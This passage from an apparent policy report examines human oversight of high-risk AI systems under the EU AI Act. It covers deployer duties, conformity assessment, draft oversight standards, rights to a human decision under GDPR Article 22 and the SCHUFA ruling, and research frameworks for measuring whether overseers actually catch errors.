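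The duty to provide training is stricter than the Act's general rule on AI literacy, which the EU rewrote in July 2026. The amended rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI but not to guarantee any particular level of it. Deployers must still give the people who oversee high-risk systems the *necessary* training.

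Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and, if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. They must keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months, and tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them. A loan applicant would therefore learn that the bank had used such a system, but not how carefully anyone had checked the result.

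A bank or other financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law counts as having fulfilled the monitoring duty, and it keeps the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but whether a bank monitors its loan system properly then depends partly on rules not written for AI. The separate duty to assign competent overseers has no such exception.

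### Who checks the system

Before sale, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements, including Article 14. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the routes, which depend mainly on why the Act treats a system as high-risk. A notified body is an organisation designated by an EU state to carry out third-party assessments. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, and common specifications are technical rules that can serve a similar purpose.

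| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as credit scoring, hiring, education and law enforcement | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems for which these do not exist, or whose provider applies them only in part | A notified body |
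| AI in products such as medical devices, where product law already demands third-party assessment | The assessor required by the product's own law |
| AI in vehicles and certain other products under separate legislation | Nobody, as far as the AI Act's own requirements are concerned |

The loan system belongs in the first row, so no independent body has to examine it before the bank buys it. The software firm checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that it designed the system accordingly. Some providers may hope to avoid even these checks, because a listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, such as when it performs only a narrow procedural task. The firm could hardly claim this for software that recommends refusing a loan.

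Requiring notified bodies to assess every hiring or lending tool would create a great deal of work for organisations that barely exist yet. The European Commission cited delays in designating assessment bodies as one reason for proposing to postpone these duties. But under self-assessment, a loan applicant has only the seller's word that an officer can override the score. An independent certificate could add some assurance, and a bank could refuse to buy the system without one, even though the Act does not require it.

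For a biometric system that needs third-party assessment, the provider can usually choose any notified body. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use the system, the market surveillance authority (the public body that supervises products on sale) acts as the notified body, according to the original text of Article 43 in SpringLex (2024). The notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can also demand further tests, and carry them out itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests. This is a more serious examination than self-assessment, but it still covers the product and the provider's organisation, not the people who will verify matches at an airport, for example, who may not have been hired yet.

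Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the Act's classification of AI in products does not adequately consider the risks specific to AI. An AI component in a product such as a medical device becomes high-risk only if the product's own law already requires third-party assessment. If that law lets a manufacturer assess the product alone, the manufacturer can add an AI safety component without bringing it into this high-risk category, however much danger the AI adds. Jacobs and the three colleagues all work for Germany's national accreditation body, which oversees independent assessors, so they may be inclined to favour outside assessment, but the gap follows from the wording of the Act.

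The July 2026 amendments added an assessment of the provider's quality management system to this route. But they also allow the Commission to limit particular requirements, which could include Article 14, where product-specific law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements are affected.

Once the assessment is complete, the provider affixes the CE marking to indicate that the system conforms to the requirements for high-risk systems and to any other EU product law that calls for the marking. The marking alone does not show that an independent body has examined the system. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the marking, so a careful buyer should look for that number. Even with a number, the marking does not establish that a particular bank has trained its officers or allows them to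 reverse a refusal.

None of these duties applies yet. Providers and deployers were due to meet most of them from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had cited the lack of harmonised standards as one reason for the delay.

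### The draft European standard

An engineer who has to build an override needs more detail than Article 14 provides. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are drafting a standard, prEN 18229-3:2026, to supply it. If they publish it and the EU then cites it in the Official Journal, a provider who follows it will have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities will assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is reason to think otherwise.

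The drafters originally covered oversight, logging and transparency in one document. By March 2026 they had moved transparency and oversight into a separate part, which Serbia's standards institute registered under that joint heading (ISS, 2026). They later separated those two topics as well. According to the scope on the British standards body BSI's comment page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, the oversight draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It applies to every sector.

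DIN, the German standards institute, sells the text of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from €105.20 but gives away the table of contents. Only the clause titles are public. They show which problems the drafters took up, but what a provider would have to do about them can only be inferred.

The section on risk management includes clauses entitled "Reaction timeframe" and "Overload and conflict". These belong together because a supervisor with too many cases at once may not be able to react in time. Suppose the bank's loan system decides most applications and flags 40 a day for a supervisor, who needs ten minutes for each, and the bank holds flagged refusals for one hour before sending them. If the flags arrive evenly over eight hours, the supervisor has 50 minutes of work in every hour and can just keep up. But if 15 arrive together, clearing them takes two and a half hours, and the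 bank will have sent more than half of the letters before she reaches them. The problem is that the design assumed an even flow of work, not that the supervisor has become less competent. A good clause on overload would make the provider calculate this before sale, and perhaps have the system hold letters until somebody has read the file.

The title doesn't make clear whether "conflict" means alarms that compete for attention or overseers who disagree. Another clause covers cases where it is technically infeasible for a person to intervene in real time.

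The draft divides oversight measures into three categories:

- **Retrospective review.** People examine outputs afterwards. A bank analyst can search three months of refusals for bias, but the applicants have already received their letters.
- **Alert-triggered intervention.** Somebody steps in after an alarm. This saves labour but misses the system's confident mistakes.
- **Continuous monitoring.** A person watches the system as it runs. This offers a better chance of noticing something that no alarm covers, at the cost of a person's full attention.

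Retrospective review takes up the most space, about two of the draft's roughly 29 pages. None of the three titles obviously describes a loan officer who decides each case before anything happens to the applicant. The drafters may include her under one of them, or they may assume that a system that only recommends needs different treatment. A certifier would need to know which is true to use the draft for the bank.

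The clauses on measures that the provider leaves to the deployer could matter even more. They cover the conditions for using such measures, "Limitations on residual risk" and notifications. Article 14 allows a provider to rely on these measures, so a provider could tell the bank to be careful instead of fixing weaknesses in its design. The titles suggest that the drafters want to limit how much risk a provider can pass on to the deployer. If the final text sets firm limits, it will close one of the larger gaps in the Act.

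The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Article 14 mentions only awareness, so the testing clause would go further. Its strength will depend on whether providers must test with people who resemble the eventual overseers, and on what happens if those people perform badly.

The draft also gives separate clauses to the functions "Disregard", "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition". The ordinary meanings of the first three suggest how they differ at the bank. An officer disregards a score when she sets it aside and assesses the application herself. She overrides it when she changes "refuse" to "lend" before the decision takes effect. She reverses it when she withdraws a refusal that the bank has already sent. Each needs different software. Reversal, for example, requires a record of everything the decision set in motion, such as a note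 sent to a credit agency, and even then it cannot restore a house that the applicant lost in the meantime.

For remote biometric identification, the drafters have included clauses on technical measures to prevent unreviewed identifications and on the reviewers' independence and competence. A system could, for example, hide the first reviewer's answer from the second until both have finished. Remote biometric identification is the clearest case where a product can enforce the kind of oversight the law requires.

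The draft's public enquiry in Germany ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's notice. The outcome is still open, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in an EU-funded project's list of standards, still lists the document as a draft. National standards bodies both comment and vote on it. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional procedure for delayed AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive, the organisations skip the usual formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If this procedure applies to the oversight draft, a serious flaw that someone found in the clause on overload might remain in the first edition.

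After publication, the oversight standard would still have to be cited in the Official Journal. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has pointed out to the Commission that it must first verify that a standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. The related draft on AI risk management went to enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a publication date of 30 March 2027. At the same pace, the oversight standard would appear around the middle of 2027, a few months before the first duties apply.

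The standards could also reduce outside checking. Until harmonised standards or common specifications exist, providers of biometric systems must have a notified body assess them. Once they exist, a provider who applies them in full may assess its own system. Supporters can argue that a precise standard leaves less to judgement. But the quality of the standard then becomes very important, because for some of the most intrusive systems the standard would replace an independent examiner.

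### Spain's guideline and ISO/IEC 42105

Spain's AI supervisory agency published a free guideline on Article 14, AESIA (2025), without waiting for the standard. The guideline grew out of a pilot scheme with companies. It is not legally binding, and the agency planned to revise it after the omnibus, but it contains examples that a bank could use immediately.

One example, similar to the loan system, is an automatic system that proposes how much aid a family in need should receive. AESIA wants an official to examine each application and validate the amount. It generally recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many cases. It advises against "human on the loop", its term for leaving people to reverse decisions afterwards, because the damage may be hard to undo. This recommendation goes well beyond Article 14, which prescribes neither arrangement. Following it would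 also be expensive, since the bank would need all 42 officers. AESIA concedes that checking every action is often impossible, and it gives no minimum time for a review.

AESIA's most distinctive recommendation is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. For example, it might propose an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income, which the official should reject and correct. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it in testing before launch and in training. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, since a deliberate error in live use could lead to an actual mistake. AESIA also wants the system to record its proposal and the person's final decision, so that a reviewer can see where they differed.

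The guideline is less strict about evidence. It lists 32 documents that providers and deployers could prepare, most of them manuals, requirements and descriptions of procedures. The only item on forced errors is a manual that describes the function. The list doesn't include the results, so a bank could have every document even if its officers had missed most of the forced errors. Assessors who use the guideline should also ask for the results.

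ISO/IEC 42105, an international draft on human oversight, has a wider scope than the Spanish guideline or the European draft. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, it covers the control and monitoring of AI systems throughout their life cycle and applies to all types of organisation. The bank could use it to organise its officers, and Vienna's energy company could use it for its email classifier, which is unlikely to count as high-risk. The German consultation on the draft ran until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

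ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance, whereas ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, sets requirements that an organisation can be certified against. A certifier could borrow ideas from ISO/IEC 42105 but would have to turn them into criteria that a bank can meet or fail. Following the guidance would not give a provider the presumption of conformity that a harmonised European standard offers.

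### Workload and authority

A software firm can design an excellent screen and still have no influence over the officer who uses it. Suppose it sells the loan system to two banks. The first gives officers ten minutes to review each refusal and praises them for finding mistakes. The second allows 40 seconds and questions anyone who reverses more than a few refusals a week. Both systems carry the same CE marking, but only the first bank has much oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier make a related criticism of the rule on automation bias, arguing that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

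The Act divides the work between the provider and the bank. The provider identifies the measures that it cannot build in and passes them to the bank in the instructions. Article 26 obliges the bank to follow the instructions and choose overseers with the necessary authority and support. If the software firm's instructions said, for instance, that no officer should review more than 48 refusals in an eight-hour day, which allows ten minutes for each, the bank with the 40-second reviews would be breaking the law.

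This answer deals with authority fairly well. Article 26 names it expressly, and an officer who needs a manager's permission for every reversal lacks it. Workload is harder, partly because the provider has little reason to write a demanding instruction. A ten-minute rule commits the bank to 13 officers, while a competitor whose instructions call only for "appropriate review" can tell the bank that four are enough, and will probably win the contract. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures, and a bank could cite this to defend having few officers on duty.

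The bank can also start lending without anyone checking the rota, because the conformity assessment covers the requirements for the system and not the deployer's duty to assign competent people. Deployers may therefore settle for whatever evidence is easiest to produce. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article for privacy professionals, reports that teams asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A market surveillance authority could later ask the bank for its logs and staffing records and compare them with the instructions. If the instructions contain no figure for time or caseload, the authority will have to decide how much time counts as "necessary support".

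## The view that people affected by a decision are owed a human

Suppose the software firm has done everything Article 14 requires, the bank's officers have enough time, and the bank is right to refuse an applicant. If oversight is only a safety control, she has nothing to complain about. Some philosophers and lawyers think the bank may still have wronged her, because nobody listened to her, gave her reasons or was open to changing the result. They want her to be able to reach a person who will do these things.

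The person who hears from people affected by a decision has a different job from the staff who supervise the system, and a bank could do either job well while neglecting the other. An officer can check hundreds of refusals without speaking to any applicants. An adviser who hears an applicant's appeal properly can still know nothing about the system's error rate.

### The argument from dignity

The dignity argument applies even if machines make no mistakes. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), bases it on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are moral agents. Someone who makes a life-changing decision about another person shows this respect by taking responsibility for the decision, knowing what it will mean for that person's life. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight". An AI system might recommend the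 same sentence as a good judge, but she thinks it cannot bear that weight, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. A judge who merely reads out the system's conclusion does not bear it either.

Susienka also objects to judging people by statistics about others, and says she deserves a judgment about her own case. The two overlap, though, because a loan officer who distrusts gaps in employment is also generalising from past borrowers.

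She argues that people who hand over hard decisions also lose a chance to question the rules they apply. A judge who must impose a harsh penalty while facing the defendant has an occasion to ask whether the law is right. If software applies the law, fewer people face that question, and citizens may come to feel less responsible for their society's rules.

Susienka's main examples are judges, doctors and citizens, who already have duties to the people they decide about. She claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and leaves the public to debate which ones. A bank's duties to a stranger who wants a loan seem weaker, though a refusal is serious if it means a family loses its home.

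### The argument from fair procedure

*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) asks whether AI could replace judges. It opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* that contrasts two kinds of doctor. One hurries between slaves and prescribes without listening or explaining. The other questions a free patient, teaches him about his illness and prescribes nothing until he consents. Both doctors might prescribe the same drug, but only the second treats the patient as someone who can reason about it.

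Tasioulas is arguing against the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who thinks that if an AI judge's opinions persuade a panel of expert lawyers as well as human judges' opinions do, it does not matter how the system produced them. Tasioulas replies that people often have reasons to care how a decision is made. For example, someone choosing a life partner has reason to make the choice herself, even if her parents would choose better. In law, he thinks clear and stable rules matter mainly because they respect people's ability to weigh reasons and act on them. He then asks whether a decision-maker without that ability can fully respect it in others.

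Tasioulas has in mind the values of explainability, answerability and reciprocity. The loan system might show that six weeks without income lowered an applicant's score. That explains the refusal but doesn't justify it, since she may want to know why such a short gap should count against her. Someone answerable for the decision would have to defend the rule or drop it. Reciprocity is harder to define. In an interview on Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Tasioulas connects it with the solidarity that is possible when one human judges another.

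Tasioulas does not conclude that AI should never replace a judge. Human procedures can be badly unfair, and he reports a study of randomly assigned US asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another admitted 88 per cent.

Hearing people out can also improve the system. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out that challenges to individual decisions can reveal systemic errors. If ten applicants complain in a week that the bank has recorded their rent twice, an analyst knows to check how it records rent. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) therefore want an individual right to challenge decisions in addition to rules for the system as a whole.

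### Huq's reply

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers these arguments and rejects a general right to a human decision. Susienka wrongly lists him among its supporters. Huq limits his claim to decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which good historical data exist, such as those on bail and welfare. He does not think machines can settle ethical questions.

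He denies that a human always respects people's dignity more than a machine does. In a busy welfare office, an applicant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a minute and may dislike her. She might prefer an impersonal machine. She also may not understand a human process any better, since a court can confuse a defendant as much as an algorithm can.

Huq takes the wish to give reasons more seriously. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for federal housing assistance failed because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person investigated and found the mistake. But Huq worries that the same right of review would also let people with weak cases talk an official into the wrong result, and that people with money and education would use it most.

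Whether appeals to a human reduce errors depends on how many wrong refusals the officer corrects and how many correct ones she reverses. Suppose the bank's system wrongly refuses 30 applicants and correctly refuses 570. Twenty of the wrongly refused and 100 of the correctly refused appeal. If the officer corrects 15 of the 20 mistakes but also reverses 20 of the 100 correct refusals, total errors rise from 30 to 35. If she reverses only five correct refusals, total errors fall to 20.

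Huq cites evidence that reviewers often make things worse. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, disparities between judges rose sharply. Studies of probation officers found that their overrides made risk assessments less accurate. He would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that does not rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards. Courts could enforce this right, and audits could uncover faults that affect thousands of people. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes up his proposal and suggests that public preferences for human decisions may fade.

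This is a good argument against having people second-guess every prediction. It is less convincing against a right to challenge a decision, because a sentencing judge with wide discretion does something quite different from an adviser who corrects a wrong income figure. Huq would say the main question is whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, not whether it made a mistake in her case. But a better system next year would not have given her housing assistance when she applied. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) goes further and argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights by promising that they will be better off.

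### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

EU law already contains a qualified version of the right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on her. The regulation's preamble gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must provide suitable safeguards. A bank that met the contract condition could refuse a loan automatically, as long as the applicant could then have a human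 intervene.

The leading case began when a German bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score. It described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said its customers made the actual decisions. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that the score itself is a decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

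The court wanted to close the gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The agency would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacks the information. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. It left a German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception, as the National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring* explains.

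In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula was not enough. If the credit agency claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

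### Why a token reviewer is not enough

Since the SCHUFA ruling, a bank that has an officer confirm each refusal may still be subject to Article 22, because the banks that bought the scores in that case also took the final step themselves. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the outcome depended on a factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

If the loan system recommends 600 refusals and officers confirm 588, they follow it 98 per cent of the time, which could well count as almost all cases. However, careful officers working with an accurate score might also agree with it that often, so the figure alone is not enough to tell whether anyone thought about the files. The ruling concerned a separate credit agency, so a bank that calculates its own scores could argue that its position is different. That argument would be weak if its officers never opened a file,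 because their signatures would add nothing to the automated result.

The EDPS reaches a similar conclusion, though it does not claim to interpret the law. It considers a process effectively automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It wants organisations to presume that a system is operating autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

Time pressure and incentives can turn a qualified reviewer into a token one. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have a tool draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, with the aim of cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agrees with the draft signs it, but one who disagrees has to revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. These investigations may help the agency find faults in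 the tool, but they also make agreeing much easier than disagreeing.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR offers little to an applicant if an officer actually weighed her score against the rest of her file, because the decision was then not solely automated. Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

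Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right only to an explanation. An applicant who learns that the bank relied on a wrong income figure cannot use it to make an officer reconsider. She would need Article 22 of the GDPR, another law or the bank's own appeals procedure. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

### Whether people find human decisions fairer

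Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others links being heard by an official with greater willingness to obey the law afterwards, though Huq notes that later researchers have challenged the evidence. This work concerns how officials treat people and leaves open whether a machine could offer a similar hearing.

In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that members of the public rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that were easier to interpret. The gap seemed to come more from beliefs that a human would be accurate and thorough than from doubts about whether the parties could have their say.

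The dignity argument has a problem if people prefer human judges mainly because they expect them to be more accurate, since that preference may weaken as machines improve. But study participants who read about an imagined case have nothing at stake, and people can owe each other respect even if survey respondents don't demand it. Perceived fairness is also a risky target for certification, because a friendly adviser with no power to change anything might make a decision seem fairer.

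### Certifying a way to be heard

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right in Article 22 has failed on all counts, from accuracy to dignity. He proposes human involvement "before, after, and above the loop" instead of a general right to a human in the loop. At the bank, this could mean consulting borrowers before choosing the scoring criteria, hearing appeals afterwards, and having executives decide whether to use scores at all.

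A certifier could examine all of these. Article 42 of the GDPR provides for voluntary certification of data-processing operations. Either a national data protection authority or the European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together, approves the criteria. In October 2022, Europrivacy became the first scheme the Board approved for use across the EU. Certificates last up to three years and do not reduce an organisation's legal responsibility. Certifying an operation suits this purpose better than certifying a product, because an operation can extend from the application form to the end of an appeal.

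An assessor deciding what to look for could draw on the IEEE's criteria on notice, opting out and challenge, and on ForHumanity's criteria for GDPR certification. It is harder to find out whether these rights work for an ordinary applicant. To test notice, the assessor could ask recently refused applicants whether they knew that software had scored them. An opt-out is of little use if choosing a human adds six weeks to the wait. To test the right to challenge, the assessor could submit an application with a deliberate error in the income record, then appeal with the correct figure and see who answers, how long it takes and whether the result changes.

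Hearing appeals takes far fewer staff than reviewing every refusal. If 5 per cent of the 600 applicants refused each day appeal and each hearing takes half an hour, the bank needs 15 hours of work a day, or two officers. Spending ten minutes on every refusal would take 13 officers. But a low number of appeals may mean only that the instructions for appealing are hard to find in the refusal letter. The assessor should compare the people who appeal with those who don't. If nearly all of those who appeal are well-off and fluent in the bank's language, the applicants with the most to lose probably still have nobody to talk to.

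## The view that oversight counts only if it is shown to work

Some researchers want evidence that a human overseer improves results before anyone counts her as a safeguard. An overseer can have an override button, a training record and a job description and still never catch a mistake. These researchers therefore want certifiers to test overseers directly, much as an assessor could test a bank by submitting a loan application with a deliberate mistake and then appealing, instead of relying on the bank's own account.

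Much of this work comes from an overlapping group in Germany that includes Markus Langer, a psychologist at the University of Freiburg, Sarah Sterz of Saarland University and Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. They do not oppose oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) warn against either dismissing oversight or writing it into law before anyone has worked out what success would mean.

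### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They count an overseer as effective if and only if she meets four conditions for doing this reliably: she can act to avert the harm (causal power), knows when to act (epistemic access), is in a fit state to act (self-control), and wants to act (fitting intentions).

Suppose a company uses a hiring tool that transcribes applicants' recorded interviews, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and recommends whom to invite. A recruiter oversees the tool.

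Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The recruiter lacks it if she changes "reject" to "invite" but the applicant is still rejected, because the company sends its letters from a list that the software exported the night before. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options". How much power an overseer needs depends on the system. The overseer of a factory robot might need a stop button, while for the overseer of a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the provider.

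Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. If the recruiter sees a score of 41 but neither the recording nor the transcript, she cannot tell that the software mistranscribed the answers of an applicant with a poor microphone. A better explanation of the score might not help her, because even a clear one may describe only how the software scored the garbled transcript. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers to be able to interpret a system's output but never mentions its input.

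An overseer has self-control if she can choose any course open to her and follow it through. Lack of sleep or the job itself can take this away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person cannot help letting her mind wander. A recruiter who has confirmed 150 sensible recommendations that day may have stopped reading them, even though she has all the power and information she needs. Shorter shifts would probably help her more than a reminder to concentrate.

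Fitting intentions are the easiest condition to overlook. A racist recruiter who overrides high scores for applicants of colour obviously lacks them, but a more ordinary failure is a conflict of roles. If a recruiter has to guard against unfairness and also send managers only the strongest candidates, inviting an applicant whom the tool may have underrated counts against the recruiter in the second role. The EDPS gives a real and much larger case, Australia's Robodebt system. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, under targets that put volume before accuracy.

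On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. An effective overseer is therefore someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions, not merely someone named on an organisation chart.

Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, and some can do either. An overseer who has to justify her decisions may pay closer attention, but if she must write a report whenever she overrides the system, she may let a doubtful output pass. A designer could use the list to look for weak points. A certifier would find it harder to use, because the definitions contain words such as "sufficient" and don't specify how much is enough in a given setting. Sterz and colleagues do say that an overseer knows enough if she knows enough to achieve her objectives, but a training record cannot establish that, so someone has to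 check whether she notices wrong scores.

### Meaningful and effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms, but the EDPS distinguishes them. It calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions and is more than a formality, which requires the person to have the power and position to monitor the system in substance. It calls oversight effective when the person's involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness.

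These definitions overlap, since both mention better decisions. The distinction is most useful if "meaningful" describes the person's part in the process and "effective" describes the results. A recruiter who has an hour for each application, the full recording and the final say plays a meaningful part. If she favours weaker candidates because they speak confidently, her oversight is not effective. Under the EDPS's exact wording, it would not be meaningful either. Conversely, a clerk who asks every applicant with bad audio to record the interview again exercises hardly any judgement but may prevent many errors.

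People who agree on the need for oversight misunderstand each other partly because they want different things from it. An applicant who wants a hearing wants someone to have a meaningful part in the decision, while a regulator who wants fewer wrongful rejections needs oversight to be effective.

The EDPS also adopts the four conditions, but it replaces self-control with "agency", which it explains as being able to override the system when appropriate. This ability is close to causal power, and a recruiter too tired to read could still have it.

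### The framework from the Dagstuhl seminar

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe. Their paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, sets out a general framework that came from a week-long seminar in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The seminar brought together specialists in AI, psychology, philosophy, law and other fields, and its report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists the framework as the main outcome.

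Human oversight can work in three ways, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. A recruiter who can run interviews herself during an outage can do this, even if she has never caught a bad score from the system. In error detection, the overseer identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, the overseer corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, ideally so well that person and system do better together than either could alone.

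The framework separates the task from its oversight, and divides oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. Gaube and colleagues illustrate it with a hiring tool like the one above. The tool transcribes poor audio less accurately, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and the errors can lower the applicant's score. A hiring manager checks individual applicants in real time, using a warning tool that tracks audio quality and transcription errors. A technician monitors overall results for problems such as shifts in scores between groups. A compliance officer decides whether reported problems amount to unfair treatment. The manager can ignore a score and assess the applicant herself, while the technician and the compliance officer can stop the hiring tool.

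The framework can also help explain why oversight failed. Gaube and colleagues say that an overseer must have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly and then be able to intervene in a way that is feasible at that moment. Suppose the manager accepts a low score that came from a garbled transcript. If no warning appeared, the software needs changing. If she overlooked a warning among 30 others, she needs a clearer screen or fewer files. If she took the warning as a sign that the applicant spoke badly, she needs training.

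The framework comes with a template for documenting all this. Just by completing it for the hiring tool, the seminar's participants found that each of the two designated overseers might assume the other would act. But the completed template leaves interventions largely to the overseers' discretion and doesn't specify how many bad scores they should catch. A company could fill in every field without knowing whether its overseers catch any, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that how to evaluate effectiveness is still an open question.

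### Oversight as signal detection

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose measuring the results of oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from background noise. In oversight, the signal is a wrong output. The overseer's detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that she catches, and her false override rate is the share of right outputs that she changes.

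Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 500 are wrong. The overseer catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones and reverses 10 per cent of the right ones.

| | Overseer flips the decision | Overseer accepts the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions (500) | 300 corrected | 200 missed |
| Right decisions (9,500) | 950 made wrong | 8,550 left right |

Errors rise from 500 to 1,150, made up of the 200 the reviewer missed and the 950 she introduced. She catches most of the system's mistakes and accepts nine out of ten of its correct decisions, yet the people affected would be better off without her. Because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, even a small rate of false overrides produces many new errors.

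The break-even point is easy to calculate. If *p* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate, oversight reduces errors only when

*f* < *d* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Here the limit is 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 3.2 per cent. Even an overseer who caught every wrong decision would have to keep her false override rate below about 5.3 per cent. The formula assumes yes-or-no decisions, where flipping a wrong answer always gives the right one. It does not cover cases where an official changes a proposed amount of aid and may replace one wrong figure with another.

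Signal detection theory also separates an overseer's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from her threshold, which is how much evidence she wants before she overrides. A simple error count mixes the two. Telling her to be more vigilant may only lower her threshold, so that she catches more errors but also introduces more by overriding correct outputs.

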